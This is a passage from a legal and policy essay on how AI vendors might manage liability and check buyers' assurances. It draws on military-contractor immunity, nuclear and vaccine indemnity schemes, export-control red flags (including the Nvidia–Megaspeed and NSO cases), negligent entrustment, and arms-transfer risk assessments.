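Scalia started from a federal statute that bars suits against the government over its officials' policy choices. Choosing a military design is such a choice, because it can mean trading some safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could hold contractors liable for the government's choices, contractors would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature. The third removes the incentive for a manufacturer to keep quiet about a risk to avoid losing the contract.

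Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that only Congress could grant this kind of immunity and that it had declined to. The Court sent the case back so the appeals court could check whether it had applied the three conditions correctly.

When this defence succeeds, nobody takes over the contractor's liability. Service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries arising from their service, so a family like Boyle's may get military benefits but no damages. Victims of a nuclear accident or the swine flu vaccine, by contrast, had someone else to claim from.

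### Whether an off-the-shelf AI model qualifies

Scalia gave two examples that matter for AI. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outwards, the defence does not apply, because the government has shown no particular interest in the hatches. The defence also would not generally cover an air conditioner built to a government contract that specified the cooling power but not the construction, because the manufacturer could meet the contract and still add whatever safety feature state law required.

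The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed these limits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* in April 2026. Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries in 2016 when a Taliban operative blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Hencely sued Fluor, a military contractor, for failing to supervise the attacker, who worked on the base for one of its subcontractors. Six justices let the suit continue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government told it to do what the suit complains about. Justice Alito and two others dissented, arguing that the Constitution bars state tort law from governing security on a base in a war zone.

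After *Hencely*, a vendor cannot count on protection just because soldiers used its model in combat. If the Army licenses a general-purpose language model by name, the purchase looks like the order for stock helicopters. A contract that requires the model to identify 95% of vehicles correctly looks like the one for the air conditioner, because it sets a result and leaves the design to the vendor. Permission to use a model for any lawful purpose, which the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, also does not specify how the model should work.

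The first condition is harder to meet with these models. An engineer can draw a hatch and an official can approve the drawing, but a model's mistakes arise from training and aren't in any design document. The vendor's best substitute is probably a test report. Suppose the Army reads that a model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in 4% of night images, considers a slower version that makes fewer such mistakes, and orders the faster one. A later suit over a misidentified ambulance would come much closer to challenging the Army's own decision. Even so, a court might ask whether accepting an error rate is the same as approving a specification.

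The vendor's position is strongest when the government orders a specific change. Suppose an agency tells a vendor to remove a step that makes the operator confirm each target, the vendor explains in writing what could go wrong, and the agency approves the new design. A claim that the missing step was a design defect would be much like the claim about the hatch. The contract would still need to be detailed. After Hurricane Katrina, the Fifth Circuit denied the defence to an engineering company whose work for the Army Corps of Engineers allegedly caused flooding in New Orleans, because the specifications were not reasonably precise.

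The scan vendor could not use the defence at a private hospital, where the government has approved nothing. Even at a military hospital, the vendor would probably fail the first condition if it had sold the hospital its standard product.

### Indemnities under Public Law 85-804

A vendor that cannot use *Boyle* might ask the government to cover claims against it instead. Most federal officials have no power to agree, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, as an open-ended indemnity would. A letter like the hospital's could therefore protect the vendor less if it came from a federal agency's managers.

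Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, allows exceptions for national defence. Under the executive order and procurement rules that implement it, an agency can indemnify a contractor against a risk that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The contractor must describe the risk and disclose its insurance, and the head of the agency must approve the indemnity. The government pays only for losses that insurance and other sources do not cover.

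Two manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam, had no such clause. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses sued its makers, who settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules and Thompson, which paid part of that sum, asked the government to reimburse them because it had ordered the herbicide and specified its contents. The Supreme Court refused in 1996 because their contracts contained no indemnity for such claims. It thought the government was unlikely to have made an unwritten promise to indemnify them, because the law allowed such promises only under detailed conditions.

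The indemnity leaves the contractor with little financial reason to be careful. Under the standard clause, if the contractor's senior managers cause harm through wilful misconduct or bad faith, the contractor loses cover for damage to its own property and for the government's claims against it, but claims by injured outsiders are still covered. An agency can still set safety requirements elsewhere in the contract and end the contract if the contractor ignores them.

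Congress went further with the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The Price-Anderson Act requires the department to indemnify them (*Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, 2021), but the department can also fine them for safety violations. Their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly breaking nuclear safety rules. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this indemnity supports safety and has no adequate alternative, though as the buyer it has an interest in keeping its contractors willing to work.

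It is unclear whether an AI failure would count as unusually hazardous. A model that helps guide missiles might qualify, because missiles are an obvious hazard. A model that reads scans in a military hospital probably would not, since ordinary insurance already covers missed diagnoses.

### What each scheme requires

The table compares the schemes from the point of view of the vendor, here the supplier of the reactor parts, vaccine or military equipment.

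| Scheme | Who pays the injured person | Who inspects | What the vendor must disclose | Vendor's remaining reason to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | The plant's operator and its insurer | The national nuclear regulator | Whatever national safety rules require | Claims by the operator, if the contract allows them |
| Price-Anderson (power plants) | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners | The regulator, insurers and an industry institute | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | Penalties from the regulator |
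| Swine flu Act | The federal government | The federal vaccine regulator | Evidence that the vaccine met federal standards | The government could recover its costs after negligence |
| *Boyle* | Nobody, if the defence succeeds | The agency that approves the specifications | Dangers that it knows of and the agency does not | It loses the defence if it hides a danger or departs from the specifications |
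| Public Law 85-804 | The vendor's insurer, then the government | The agency that buys the product | The hazard and its own insurance | Safety terms in the contract |

Most of these arrangements depend on a public body with its own engineers or scientists, which a hospital's promise to take responsibility does not provide. The condition in *Boyle* about warnings is easier to copy. The hospital could agree to indemnify the vendor only for failures that the vendor had disclosed before the sale. A vendor that wanted full indemnity would then have to hand over its full list of missed tumours, so the hospital would know what its radiologists had to look for.

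### Applying the nuclear model to AI

Lawmakers channelled nuclear liability to plant operators partly because operators, who run the reactors every day, were best placed to keep their plants safe. A vendor might like a similar law for AI that makes the buyer liable, since the buyer decides where and how to use the system. But the buyer may not be best placed to keep an AI model safe. A hospital that uses a model over the internet, for example, cannot inspect its training or stop the vendor from updating it.

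Trout therefore proposes making the developer of a leading general-purpose model the only party liable to outsiders for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

Trout supports developer liability by citing economic research that finds developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Buyers can help, but they can do less as models become more autonomous or as developers come to know more than buyers about how the models fail. The insurance requirement addresses developers that could never pay for a catastrophe and so have too little reason to prevent one, because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. Trout also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, and an annual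 premium would make them pay for those risks in advance.

The cap is the most debatable part of this plan. Trout argues that without one, insurers would charge too much or refuse to sell cover, and that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. Law professor Gabriel Weil would instead let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers also pay for risks too large to insure. This would put more pressure on developers, but juries would have to estimate the probability of disasters that never happened.

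Trout also expects insurers to pool their capacity and pay for inspections and safety research, as nuclear insurers did. The recent AI exclusions suggest that insurers would not do this quickly unless the law required it. Nuclear power also needed public money, because private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant when Congress passed Price-Anderson in 1957. The government added up to $500 million. No accident has cost the American scheme more than Three Mile Island, so the scheme's record is weak evidence of how insurers would cope with a catastrophe.

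Making developers exclusively liable could make buyers careless, just as channelling liability to operators may make suppliers careless. Suppose a power company gives an AI agent control of its grid, switches off the limits the developer had set, and causes a blackout across several states. Under Trout's plan, the people harmed could claim only from the developer. If lawmakers copied the Paris Convention's exception for contracts, the developer could recover what it paid from a power company that had promised to keep those limits on.

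Buyers have more control over open-weight models, which they can download, retrain and run on their own computers. The original developer may not know who is using the model and cannot update or withdraw a buyer's copy. A buyer that has retrained one to control a power grid is in much the same position as a nuclear plant operator, and the argument from nuclear law for channelling liability to the buyer is strongest in that case.

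## Checking the buyer's assurances before and after delivery

In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer through a dealer in New Jersey. Hospitals use these fast electrical switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the paperwork, the order was for a hospital in Soweto, although a hospital needs only a few at a time. The real customer was in Pakistan. US agents, acting on a tip, got the manufacturer to disable the first batch before it shipped, and Karni later went to prison.

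Before selling dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, an exporter often has to obtain an end-use statement. In it, the buyer names the user, describes the purpose and promises not to pass the goods on. The hospital's promise to have a radiologist review every scan is similar, because it concerns conduct after delivery that the vendor may not be able to observe. Export control has the most developed rules for testing such promises, and an AI vendor can adopt most of them even where no law requires it to.

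### When a seller "knows" that a promise is false

Many US export rules apply only if the seller knows that the goods are going to a forbidden user or use. Under the definition enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. According to NYU Compliance Enforcement, a law school blog, the high-probability standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and in the US law against foreign bribery since 1988.

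In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the change never took effect. The standard would have made it easier to penalise sellers who honestly missed what others would have noticed.

Suppose a radiologist tells the scan vendor's sales manager that her team has no time to open half the images, and the manager changes the subject. Under the export standard, the vendor could already count as knowing that the hospital's promise is false. That standard does not govern an ordinary sale to a local hospital, but negligence law is broader and also covers what the vendor should have known.

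BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its guidance to exporters, warns that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. It also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Deliberately avoiding bad news does not protect a company, and officials usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

### From the order to a decision

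An exporter starts by identifying the end user, who may not be the company placing the order. The scan vendor should likewise ask who will review the drafts, because the hospital may plan to send its night scans to an outside reading company whose radiologists never agreed to the conditions in the hospital's letter. The vendor also needs to know how many reviewers there will be, what their qualifications are and how many hours they will have.

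The exporter then compares the stated use with the order. BIS gives the example of equipment built for 120 volts going to a country that uses 220. The hospital equivalent would be a request to send drafts to patients' records before a radiologist approves them. The vendor should also ask to see the hospital's business case. If the projected savings equal the salaries of most of its radiologists, the hospital cannot also plan to have them read every scan properly.

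A red flag is a fact that suggests the stated use is false. Several of the flags on BIS's list have close counterparts in a promise of human review:

| Export red flag | Counterpart in a promise of human review | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is reluctant to discuss the end use | Managers will not say who reviews scans at night | They are still negotiating with a reading company |
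| The buyer declines routine installation or training | The hospital refuses a trial with planted errors | It fears that a false report could reach a patient |
| The product does not fit the buyer's business | A clinic with no radiologist orders the scan reader | It has a contract with radiologists elsewhere |
| The buyer does not know how the product performs but still wants it | Nobody at the hospital has asked which tumours the model misses | The managers have left this to the radiologists |

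An exporter that finds a red flag has to ask about it and then reassess all the information. If the buyer can explain the flag, the sale can go ahead. Repeating the promise more firmly doesn't explain the flag, so the vendor should ask for evidence that would look different if the promise were false. For instance, if the hospital refuses to share its logs because of patient privacy, the vendor can ask for approval times without names or images. If the hospital refuses to share those too, privacy becomes a less convincing reason.

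The vendor should record each answer the buyer gives, the evidence for it and who accepted it. US exporters must keep their records for five years, and BIS wants responsible senior officials to evaluate what employees learn. At the scan vendor, the person who decides should not earn a commission on the sale.

If doubts remain, BIS tells the exporter to abandon the sale, or to send BIS all the relevant information, usually as a licence application, and wait. The scan vendor has no equivalent office to ask, because a medical-device regulator can decide whether a model is fit for a stated use but does not normally approve one hospital's staffing plan. The vendor therefore has to resolve its doubts itself, narrow the permitted use, or refuse the sale, as some arms-transfer rules require governments to do.

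The scan vendor should also be stricter than BIS in one respect. BIS generally lets exporters rely on what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires more. That makes sense when most buyers are honest and checking every one would slow ordinary trade. But the scan vendor considers its model unready without a radiologist, so it needs evidence that the review works even if nothing about the hospital looks suspicious. It can reasonably ask for four things before delivery:

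- a staffing plan with hours per scan
- access to approval logs
- a trial with planted errors
- a contractual right to repeat the trial and inspect the records

### The EU's rule on surveillance technology

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, 2021/821, makes checks by exporters part of the licensing system. Article 5 concerns cyber-surveillance items, meaning those specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunications systems. Some are on the EU's control list and need a licence anyway. Article 5 also covers unlisted items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

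Suppose a German company wants to sell a police force outside the EU an unlisted product that secretly searches a city's camera footage for particular faces. The force promises to look only for violent criminals, but in its research the company finds a tender document in which the force asks for a tool to identify protesters. If the company is now aware that the product is intended for repression, it must notify the German authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. The authorities can also impose a licence requirement by telling the company about the risk.

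Critics can object that this rewards ignorance, since a company that never looks for the tender document is never "aware" of the intended use. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines partly answer this. Under them, an exporter is aware only if it has actual knowledge, so a possibility of misuse is not enough, but exporters are also expected to take steps to assess the risk. EU countries can go further and require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion.

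The rule would not cover the scan reader, which does not covertly monitor anyone, or sales of surveillance software from one EU country to another. Other AI vendors could still use its idea that a bad finding triggers a specific duty to tell someone outside the company. For example, a scan vendor could agree with its insurer to report any buyer whose review fails a test.

### Nvidia and the boxes that stayed closed

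The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this a public reversal, because Huang had long denied the smuggling.

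Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia had reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer about three years earlier. A congressional aide pointed out that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days before. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that the review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

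That is hard to reconcile with BIS's list, which includes a customer with "little or no business background". The list now also includes orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. Neither fact proves that Megaspeed planned to smuggle anything, since a new cloud company may have no revenue yet, but BIS expects the seller to ask for an explanation.

Huang told the senators that Nvidia became suspicious during a later site visit, when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026)). An inspection is worth little if the buyer decides what the inspector can open. Suppose a buyer has 1,000 servers on its books and has secretly sent 20 of them abroad. An inspector who picks 100 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing,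 but the chance may be zero if the buyer picks them. Likewise, the vendor should choose which approvals to examine in the hospital's logs.

A joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republicans, reports that Teter dated his order to block sales to October 2025. If October is right, Nvidia did not block sales to the company until four months after the inspection.

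Even a prompt block might not have stopped every sale, because Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those on. According to the same House summary, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the makers supplying Southeast Asia about its blocks on companies in a former Megaspeed executive's network. He also testified that Nvidia did not tell the US government when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. A vendor that sells AI through resellers needs a way to tell them when it blocks a buyer, or the buyer can order from one of them instead.

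Teter defended Nvidia's inability to track its products by comparing them to Dell laptops and to Toyota trucks that ended up with ISIS. The comparison fairly describes the hardware, which Teter said had no inherent tracking mechanism, but BIS names advanced computing items among the products whose ultimate owner an exporter would typically know. Asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold, Teter answered, "Every one? No." *THE AGENDA* (Bardella, 2026), a commentary by a former congressional adviser, cites further testimony that Nvidia's checks at Megaspeed did not cover every chip.

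Buyers also had a say in how the government would restrict some lawful sales. The House summary reports that after the administration decided to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Teter showed draft security conditions to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and passed their position to US officials. Asking buyers whether a condition is workable is reasonable, but a seller that represents its customers in these talks is a poor judge of how much checking they need. Teter testified that Nvidia had done no checks on H200s inside China, Bardella reports.

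Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. On 6 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said there was "absolutely" no evidence that Nvidia or Huang had committed a crime (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). He added that anyone at Nvidia would face charges if such evidence emerged (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*, 2026).

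Congress is also still investigating. The House chairmen who released Teter's transcript questioned whether Nvidia had "maintained basic export control compliance systems" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026)). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

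According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. One has pleaded guilty. These cases show that buyers' assurances can fail on a large scale. The share of assurances that are false is unknown because nobody knows how many diversions went unnoticed.

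### NSO Group and the customer who runs the system

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The company has said that it sells only to governments, under contracts that limit Pegasus to fighting terrorism and serious crime. But researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and human rights activists. NSO usually answered that its customers ran the spyware and that it could not see whom they targeted.

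WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 devices. NSO claimed the immunity that its customers had as foreign governments, but a federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2021. WhatsApp's lawyers then used NSO's testimony to argue that a customer did little more than enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable for violating federal and California hacking laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service.

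In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages that October to nine times the compensation, about $4 million, but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed, arguing that the order threatened its existence.

The case does not make vendors liable for everything their customers do. WhatsApp sued NSO over its own part in breaking into WhatsApp's systems, and a scan vendor does not break into anyone's systems. But a vendor that argues the customer operates the system can expect a court to compare that claim with how the system works. The scan vendor would find it hard to argue that the hospital operates the model if the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor sets its sensitivity and the hospital only uploads images.

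NSO said customers had to hand over their logs if it investigated a complaint, and court filings show that it had cut off ten of them for misuse. These checks depended heavily on someone outside NSO discovering an attack. A patient whose tumour the model missed is even less likely to complain in time, because she may not learn of the mistake for a year.

### Monitoring, audits and suspension

Export checks continue after delivery. BIS treats a request to service or upgrade an item as a red flag if someone has altered the item for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. An exporter of machine tools may get a service or upgrade request every few years. An AI vendor updates its product much more often, so it has many chances to reconsider a buyer.

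Routine monitoring can cover only a few figures, such as scans per radiologist, time per approval and how often anyone changes a draft. An audit adds visits, interviews and planted errors. Either may reveal that the hospital has broken its promise, so the contract should specify what happens next.

Suppose the hospital has promised that its radiologists will catch 80% of planted errors, and the vendor plants 50. Suspending the model whenever they catch fewer than 40 would be unfair, because a team with a true catch rate of 80% would fall below 40 about 42% of the time. If the threshold is 35, that team would fail only about 3% of the time, while a team with a true catch rate of 40% would almost always fail. The vendor could repeat the test if the radiologists catch 35 to 39.

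Suspension can also hurt patients if the hospital depends on the model. The contract could instead have the vendor reduce the model's role in stages, for example by first hiding its draft until the radiologist has recorded a reading. The vendor would withdraw the model completely if the hospital refused that change or the failures continued.

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how a partial withdrawal can work. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the military's intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft then ordered a second review by outside lawyers.

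In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It kept providing the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity.

Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the customer used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought, without looking at the customer's data. A vendor can therefore detect some misuse without reading what a buyer stores. However, Microsoft also had those records during its first review, and it acted only after journalists told it what to look for. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the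 first story, so withdrawing a service ends the vendor's contribution but not necessarily the surveillance.

### Systems the vendor cannot see

Checking a buyer's assurances is easiest when the model runs on the vendor's servers. Many military and intelligence agencies, and some hospitals, want a copy on a network with no outside connection. The vendor then receives no logs, cannot see the questions or answers, and cannot switch the model off remotely. Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and Anthropic had a similar problem with military use of its models.

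Better monitoring software would not solve this, because the owner isolates the network to stop information from leaving. If the work is secret, the owner may also be legally unable to let the vendor's staff inspect it.

A vendor can still arrange some substitutes before delivery. The software could store approval times on the isolated network. An auditor with security clearance could then examine them there and report only whether the buyer had passed. The software could also require a new licence key every six months, which the vendor would issue only after a satisfactory audit. But a key that expires during an emergency could do more harm than the misuse it was meant to prevent, and a technically capable buyer might remove the key requirement.

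Hiding the draft until the radiologist has recorded a reading also works without a connection, as long as the buyer cannot change the software. If the vendor can arrange none of these measures, it should assume when deciding whether to sell that it will never learn what happens after delivery. It should then rely on the buyer's promise of review only as far as it tested that promise before delivery.

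### Honest buyers who trust the system too much

Export law is mainly designed to catch buyers who lie about where goods will go or how they will be used. Karni's case involved that kind of lie, and the spark gaps themselves would have worked perfectly. The scan vendor is mainly worried about a hospital that tells the truth and uses the model exactly as agreed, but still misses tumours because its radiologists trust the model's drafts.

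Such a hospital could pass every check on its honesty. Its managers would name the radiologists, show the staffing plan and open the logs, which might record two minutes spent on each scan. The radiologists might still catch only 40% of the model's misses.

The same red flag can therefore call for different responses. When a buyer wants a product without knowing how it performs, an exporter worries that the buyer is a front for someone else, and proof of the buyer's identity and business may resolve that worry. A hospital's ignorance is probably genuine, and proof of good faith won't remedy it. The radiologists need to see which tumours the model misses, practise on those cases and then show in a test that they can catch them.

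## Deciding when to refuse the sale

If it learns before delivery that an honest hospital will still miss too many tumours, the vendor has to decide whether to sell anyway. In a few areas, the law treats supplying a product as wrongful even when the product works and the buyer wants it.

### A mother's warning to a gun dealer

In June 2012 Janet Delana called Odessa Gun & Pawn, a shop in Missouri, and begged the manager not to sell her daughter a gun. She told him her daughter, Colby Weathers, was severely mentally ill and had bought a gun there the month before and tried to kill herself. She gave him Weathers's full name, birth date and Social Security number, and predicted that Weathers would return once her disability payment arrived. Two days later the manager sold Weathers a gun and ammunition, and within an hour she had shot and killed her father.

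Weathers had passed the background check, and the manager had been trained never to refuse a customer who passed it. A federal statute also protects gun sellers from most lawsuits over their customers' crimes. In *Delana vs. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of Missouri held that this statute barred Delana's ordinary negligence claim but not her negligent entrustment claim, which Congress had expressly exempted.

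Missouri's rule on negligent entrustment follows section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A supplier is liable if it provides a "chattel" (a movable object) to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The likely misuse can stem from youth, inexperience, or another cause, and the supplier is also liable to others it should expect the use to endanger. The trial judge had thought the rule covered only lenders, because a seller gives up control of the object for good. The Supreme Court of Missouri disagreed, since the official comment to section 390 lists sellers among the suppliers it covers. The court sent the claim back for trial, and the shop later settled for $2.2 million.

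Delana did not need to show that the gun was defective. The background check did not protect the shop from the claim, because the manager knew something that did not appear in the check. A promise from Weathers to be careful would not have helped either, since she was the person the shop had reason to distrust. The scan vendor would be in a similar position if the hospital held every licence but the vendor's own trial had shown the hospital's radiologists approving drafts in four seconds.

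A patient would still have trouble using this rule. A vendor that provides a model over the internet would argue that it has not supplied a chattel. Courts have mostly applied the rule to buyers who were plainly unfit, such as children or people who were drunk or seriously ill, whereas a hospital is a licensed professional organisation. The seller's knowledge must also be fairly specific. The Supreme Court of Missouri cited an earlier case in which a petrol station that sold a boy a small amount of petrol was not liable, because it had no reason to expect him to do anything dangerous with it. A vendor that knows only that radiologists in general trust AI too much is closer to the petrol station than to the gun shop.

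### The limits of a duty to stop selling

Defence lawyers can cite a Supreme Court decision that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic painkiller, and had a rare reaction that destroyed much of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury ordered the manufacturer, Mutual Pharmaceutical, to pay her $21 million. Under New Hampshire law, Mutual had a duty not to sell an unreasonably dangerous product, and could meet it by changing either the drug's design or its label. It could do neither because, as the legal blog InsureReinsure explains, sulindac is a single molecule that nobody could redesign, and federal law requires a generic drug to have the same ingredients and labelling as the brand-name original.

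When a company cannot obey both state and federal law, federal law prevails, which lawyers call pre-emption. The federal First Circuit thought the laws did not conflict, because Mutual Pharmaceutical could have obeyed both by not selling its drug sulindac in New Hampshire. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this "stop-selling" argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that if leaving the market counted as obeying both laws, the two would hardly ever conflict and this kind of pre-emption would mean almost nothing. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, complained that the decision left a seriously injured customer "without any remedy" (quoted in Singh 2013, *Details*).

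The law firm Ballard Spahr's *Supreme Court Rejects 'Stop-Selling' Argument in Conflict Preemption Cases* points out that the holding is not limited to drugs. But the holding requires a real conflict with federal law, and the scan vendor would struggle to find one. No federal law stops it from adding a mode that hides the draft, or from turning down a hospital with too few radiologists. The vendor might have an argument if it needed a regulator's permission to make the software change that the patient says it should have made.

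*Bartlett* also concerned a drug that nobody could make safer for anyone in the state, whereas Delana's claim was about a sale to one customer after a specific warning. *Bartlett* limits what state law can require of a manufacturer when federal law prevents it from changing its product. The decision leaves a vendor free to refuse a sale and gives it no right to sell to a buyer it has good reason to distrust.

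### Absolute bars and risk assessments in arms transfers

The most detailed rules on refusing a sale concern weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires each member state to decide whether to authorise exports of conventional arms, their ammunition and their parts.

Article 6 requires a state to refuse certain transfers, whatever the buyer promises or the seller would gain. The state must refuse if the transfer would break a UN arms embargo or the state's other treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows, when it decides, that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

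If Article 6 does not apply, the exporting state assesses the risks under Article 7. It considers whether the weapons would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether they could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It must then consider whether anything would reduce those risks, such as a joint programme with the importing state. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export.

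States disagree about whether the word "overriding" lets them weigh a likely violation against the benefits to security. The European Union also requires its members to refuse if there is a "clear risk" of serious violations of humanitarian law. Under either rule, an importing state's promise to use the weapons lawfully counts only to the extent that it makes a violation less likely.

The treaty binds only states, so a missile manufacturer cannot break it, though exporting without a licence can be a crime under national law. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and a scan reader isn't a weapon. An AI vendor can still copy the treaty's structure by listing a few uses it will refuse whatever the buyer promises and assessing the risks of everything else. Several European courts have had to decide how such an assessment should treat a buyer's assurances.

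### The Saudi assurances and the empty column

In March 2015, a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen, partly with British weapons. When the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) asked how the UK government knew that the coalition was obeying the laws of war, an official replied that "the Saudis have given us assurances". Britain had also offered training and advice.

The Ministry of Defence kept a record, called the Tracker, of incidents that might have broken humanitarian law. By January 2016 it listed 114, and for most of the strikes the ministry could not identify a legitimate military target. That August a coalition air strike on a hospital in Abs killed 19 civilians. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, regularly gave the coalition its hospitals' coordinates.

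The Tracker originally had a column headed "IHL breach?" (international humanitarian law), but officials never filled it in. They later removed the column and kept no record of why. CAAT argued that without such assessments, nobody could judge whether the Saudi assurances and the British training were working. The government replied that an exporting state is not a court and could not sensibly rule on events in someone else's war.

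In *The Queen (on the application of Campaign Against the Arms Trade)* (2019), the English Court of Appeal accepted that the government's efforts with Saudi Arabia were "genuine and extensive" but found its decision on arms exports unlawful. Ministers had to assess past violations where they could before estimating the risk of future ones, even if some incidents would remain unclear. The court required them to take the decision again but did not order them to stop the exports.

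The government did so in July 2020. It found some possible violations, treated them as isolated incidents, and resumed granting licences. Popplewell and Henshaw (2023) dismissed a second challenge in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, giving some of their reasons in a secret judgment. The first case therefore changed how the government had to make its decision without changing the final outcome.

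Popplewell and Henshaw quote EU guidance that an assessment should cover the recipient's past and present record, its intentions "as expressed through formal commitments", and its capacity to use the equipment lawfully. The hospital's letter is evidence only of its intentions. The vendor would need the radiologists' results on planted errors as evidence of their record, and the staffing plan as evidence of their capacity. If the vendor collects approval logs but never counts how many errors the radiologists caught, it makes the same mistake as the officials who left the column empty.

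### Two governments and the same fighter jet

British and Dutch companies supply parts for the F-35, a fighter jet that Israel has used in Gaza. Courts in both countries have ruled on whether those supplies could continue.

The Netherlands issued an open-ended licence in 2016 for exports of F-35 parts, including to Israel. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the minister reviewed the licence and left it in place. In February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the government to stop exports to Israel because of a clear risk of serious violations, according to Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025).

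The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned that order in October 2025 but did not restore the exports. It held that judges should not assess the risk themselves, and gave the minister six weeks to assess it under the clear-risk test. A minister has no duty to reopen an old licence when circumstances change, but must apply that test if they do. According to a government letter on the ruling, reproduced on berthub.eu, the test leaves no room for wider foreign-policy interests.

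The new assessment came in November 2025, a month after a ceasefire in Gaza. According to the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament, a month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last, so Israel stayed excluded from the licence pending another review. That review, in mid-May 2026, had the same result, and another will follow within six months, according to the government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026).

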